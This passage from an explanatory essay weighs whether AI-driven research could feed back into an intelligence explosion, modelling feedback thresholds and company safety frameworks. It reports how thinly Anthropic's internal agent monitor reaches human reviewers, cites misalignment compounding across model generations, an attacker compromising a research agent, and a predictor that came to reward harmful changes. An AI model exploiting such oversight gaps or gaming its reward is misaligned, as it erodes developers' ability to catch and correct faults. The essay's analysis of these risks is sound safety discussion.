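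The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another and that researchers keep doing the same mix of work. But researchers can run experiments while they write code, or use AI to plan experiments more carefully and run fewer of them. The calculation is only a rough estimate, but it shows how AI could write most of a company's code without doubling its rate of progress.

Capability scores also don't show how much of the acceleration in AI progress came from AI's own work. Anthropic fitted a trend to its models' scores on a general capability index and found that growth was 1.86 times as fast after Claude Opus 4.5 as before it, or 4.28 times as fast if the break was placed at Opus 4.6 instead. The second estimate depends on a period of about two months, which is too short to establish a sustained doubling of the growth rate.

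### When feedback accelerates

A company can get a large benefit from feedback without setting off an intelligence explosion. Suppose one unit of improvement makes the next round of research better, which returns a fraction g of a unit. That returns g² in the following round, and so on. If g is below 1, the total is

- 1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1 / (1 − g)

At g = 0.5, the original unit becomes 2 units in total, and at g = 0.9 it becomes 10. At g = 1, every round returns a full unit and the total has no finite limit. Above 1, each return is larger than the one before. These are the running totals, counting the original unit as the first round:

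| g | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 4.1 | 6.5 | 9.9 |
| 1.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 50.0 |
| 1.1 | 6.1 | 15.9 | 1,164 |

After five rounds, a loop that will level off at 10 isn't very different from one that will keep accelerating, so noisy measurements would make them hard to tell apart.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, develops a fuller model with a similar threshold. It includes the growing difficulty of research and the delay before an improvement becomes useful. The quantity that plays the role of g is

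- R = χ · a / σ

The gain, a, is how much a small increase in AI's research ability would raise research productivity if none of the benefit were lost. The fraction that remains after losses from failed tests, slow reviews or ideas that never reach the next model is χ. The hardness, σ, measures how much productivity falls because the easier discoveries have already been made. The effects of a small improvement grow over successive development cycles if R is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

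For example, suppose an improvement to a model would raise research productivity by 6%, but only half of this gain survives, while further progress becomes 5% harder. R is then 3/5, or 0.6. If the company clears its review backlog so that 90% of the gain survives, R rises to 5.4/5, or 1.08, crossing the threshold without the model becoming more capable. People can remain part of a loop that is above the threshold if they don't slow it too much.

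In Burtsev's model, the delay τ between an improvement and its return in a successor limits the growth rate of the effects to ln R / τ, however much research a company does in parallel. With R = 1.2 and a delay of six months, the effect of a small improvement takes at least 23 months to double. Cutting the delay to three months would halve that minimum.

Rising difficulty can also end the acceleration. In Burtsev's reference scenarios, hardness doubles by the time research is halfway to the limit of the current approach. If R starts at 1.5 and the surviving gain stays the same, R falls to 1 a third of the way to that limit and to 0.75 at the halfway point. A new approach could move the limit and start another period of acceleration.

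In the simplest version of the model, more compute or staff speeds up progress without changing R. Rapid progress therefore doesn't prove that feedback is self-amplifying, and progress may still look ordinary when R has just passed the threshold of 1. Two companies can also cross the threshold together. If each unit of improvement at either company leads to 0.7 units of further improvement there and 0.4 at the other, neither company would accelerate alone, but together they have an R of 1.1.

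Cunningham and colleagues, whom Burtsev cites, independently derive a closely related threshold from economic elasticities (the percentage change in one quantity when another changes by 1%). They judge the current feedback too weak to sustain itself. This fits the amount of human help OpenAI's agents still need, although neither company publishes the figures needed to calculate R. The share of code that AI writes is weak evidence of how much of that code's benefit carries over to the next model, or how quickly the remaining problems get harder.

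### From faster research to catastrophe

The first step in the argument that this loop could end in catastrophe is that people have less time to respond. Suppose a company releases a major model every six months and independent testers need two months to find its serious faults. That leaves four months to fix them before the next release. If the cycle shrinks to six weeks, the next model comes out before the testers have finished.

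In the second step, fewer people check what happens between the evidence and the next training run. At Anthropic, human code review has already become a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes. Anthropic estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. But a reviewer closely related to the model that wrote the code might miss the same faults that model missed.

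People already see only a small part of what the agents do. According to Raj, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any time in August. An online monitor checks every action before it happens. That month it blocked at least 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those reach a person.

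Researchers' approval of an AI system's successor can also become a formality. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, compares this to a judge deciding on bail after an opaque AI system has labelled the defendant high-risk. If experienced judges tend to defer to a fairly simple system in a familiar setting, researchers may find it even harder to reject a far more capable system's argument that its successor is safe.

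Third, models may pass their faults to their successors. Anthropic worries that the rare cases of misalignment in today's models, where a model acts against its developers' intentions, could become more frequent and harder to understand as models build other models. Sarma and colleagues warn that an attacker who compromised a research agent could subtly influence future systems, because such agents have insider access to a company's code, data and models.

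Suppose a fault affects one in 10,000 actions, building a successor with the faulty model's help doubles this rate, and checks then remove 60% of the faults. Each generation has 0.8 times the fault rate of the one before, so the fault gradually disappears. If rushed checks remove only 40%, each generation has 1.2 times the previous rate, and after ten generations the fault affects about six in 10,000 actions. Better capability scores wouldn't show this increase, just as user ratings didn't show the loss of safety in one of RSI Arena's models.

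The last step is that AI's abilities outgrow people's capacity to control them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* calls the difference between the two the capability–control gap:

- G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

The gap widens whenever AI systems' capabilities grow faster than people's capacity to evaluate, monitor and interrupt them. These quantities have no common unit, so the formula expresses the concern but can't predict when control will fail. A widening gap doesn't guarantee a catastrophe, since the safeguards may still be more than sufficient. Human extinction would require further failures, including failed attempts to intervene and recover.

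OpenAI says it doesn't know how to reach fully recursive self-improvement safely. Fortune (2026) reports that many safety experts fear an intelligence explosion because alignment research might not keep pace with other abilities. The companies' own figures give some support to the earlier steps of the argument, but the claim that faults compound over generations is still mostly speculative.

### Compute, experiments and checks in the outside world

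One objection is that AI can't overcome a shortage of computing power by reasoning better. Training large models requires chips and electricity, and Anthropic accepts that chip production or the power grid could become the main limit. It also thinks current trends could flatten because research judgment doesn't improve with more data and compute, but considers this unlikely.

Conitzer replies that better algorithms could let an AI system train a more powerful successor on existing hardware. He tried a very small version of this himself by asking an AI model, as an ordinary user, to train a language model from scratch. It did so after a single prompt, but the result was far less capable than the model that trained it. The experiment shows that AI can carry out many of the necessary steps, but not that it can discover the better algorithms his reply depends on.

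Compute can also move to other projects when a company restricts one of them. After OpenAI tightened security for its Astra model in August 2026, the number of processors allocated to Astra-class training fell by 59.2% within a week. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline. Total use in the training work OpenAI analysed therefore fell by only about 2%. A limit on one model may slow the loop less than expected if researchers can continue their experiments on another.

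Experiments also take time, and extra labour cannot make a week-long training run finish in a day. This is the delay in Burtsev's model, and it is a good reason to doubt that a model could transform itself overnight. Companies can run smaller experiments or predict results without running any, but LM2LM's predictor came to reward harmful changes when it received no new results. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and AI can already speed up much of that work.

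The need for real-world checks is a stronger objection to claims about sudden change in society than to claims about the loop. Even a more intelligent system can't learn what a drug does over decades without waiting decades. But an AI company can test a coding model in software, so this limit does little to slow the loop. The slowest checks are often those for rare or delayed harm, and they slow development only if companies wait for the results.

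AI could also speed up safety research. In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In a week, two researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. However, the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

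Conitzer supports using AI for some of this research but doubts that companies can safely hand over all of it. Creating the system that takes over would be the last alignment work people did, so they would have to get that system right without its help. He also says researchers disagree about whether a successful loop would produce a more powerful version of today's software, a system that runs robots and factories, or one whose reasoning people can't follow at all. Good cybersecurity could help with the first but would be far from enough for the third.

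### What the safety thresholds measure

Both companies have safety frameworks that call for stronger precautions once AI contributes enough to AI research. Their 2025 versions set these thresholds:

| Framework and level | What a model must be able to do | What this mainly measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Help as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Productivity |
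| OpenAI, Critical | Act as a superhuman research scientist, or produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Autonomy or speed |
| Anthropic, AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher | Autonomy |
| Anthropic, AI R&D-5 | Cause two years of progress in effective compute, at the 2018–2024 average rate, to happen in one | Speed |

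Effective compute combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year, so fitting two years of that growth into one year would mean a roughly 1,000-fold increase.

The speed of progress matters for safety whatever its cause, because it determines how long people have to react. But a company that wants to know whether AI caused the acceleration has to separate AI's contribution from that of new chips and additional staff. Anthropic tried to do this by estimating the uplift needed to double progress, and the dispute with Redwood Research shows that such an estimate depends heavily on the assumed relationship between labour and progress.

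Autonomy thresholds have a different weakness, since a model could replace every junior researcher without improving its methods. OpenAI's requirement that the faster pace last for several months comes closest to measuring recursion, because a single lucky discovery wouldn't be enough to meet it. But a model that made improvements very quickly could also meet it without getting better at making them. None of the four thresholds requires evidence that a later model is better than an earlier one at producing successors.

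In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different kind of limit. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* argues for tracking how well a model predicts text after its initial training, as measured by perplexity, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that comes next. On OpenAI's test data, log perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, Pachocki wants companies to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before going beyond it.

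A shared limit would be useful even without agreement on whether a loop was recursive. But thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, objects that scores are hard to compare between companies that use different data and tokenizers. Perplexity also doesn't capture improvements from post-training, the stage at which CARE, SEAL and A-Evolve-Training operate. OpenAI's score changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although its models became much more capable.

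Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting on how much of their research companies have automated, how much compute goes to experiments that AI directs, or how much of the improvement in models comes from AI-generated ideas. Anthropic's index now addresses the first gap for one company. The third is the most relevant to recursion, and the public evidence on it is so far mostly anecdotal. Pachocki says that AI made meaningful design contributions to OpenAI's 2026 models and that a cascade of AI-discovered breakthroughs could begin as soon as 2027. A company could test the claim about design contributions by training otherwise identical models with and without them. It could also run a swap test on successive models as researchers, giving each the same amount of human help.
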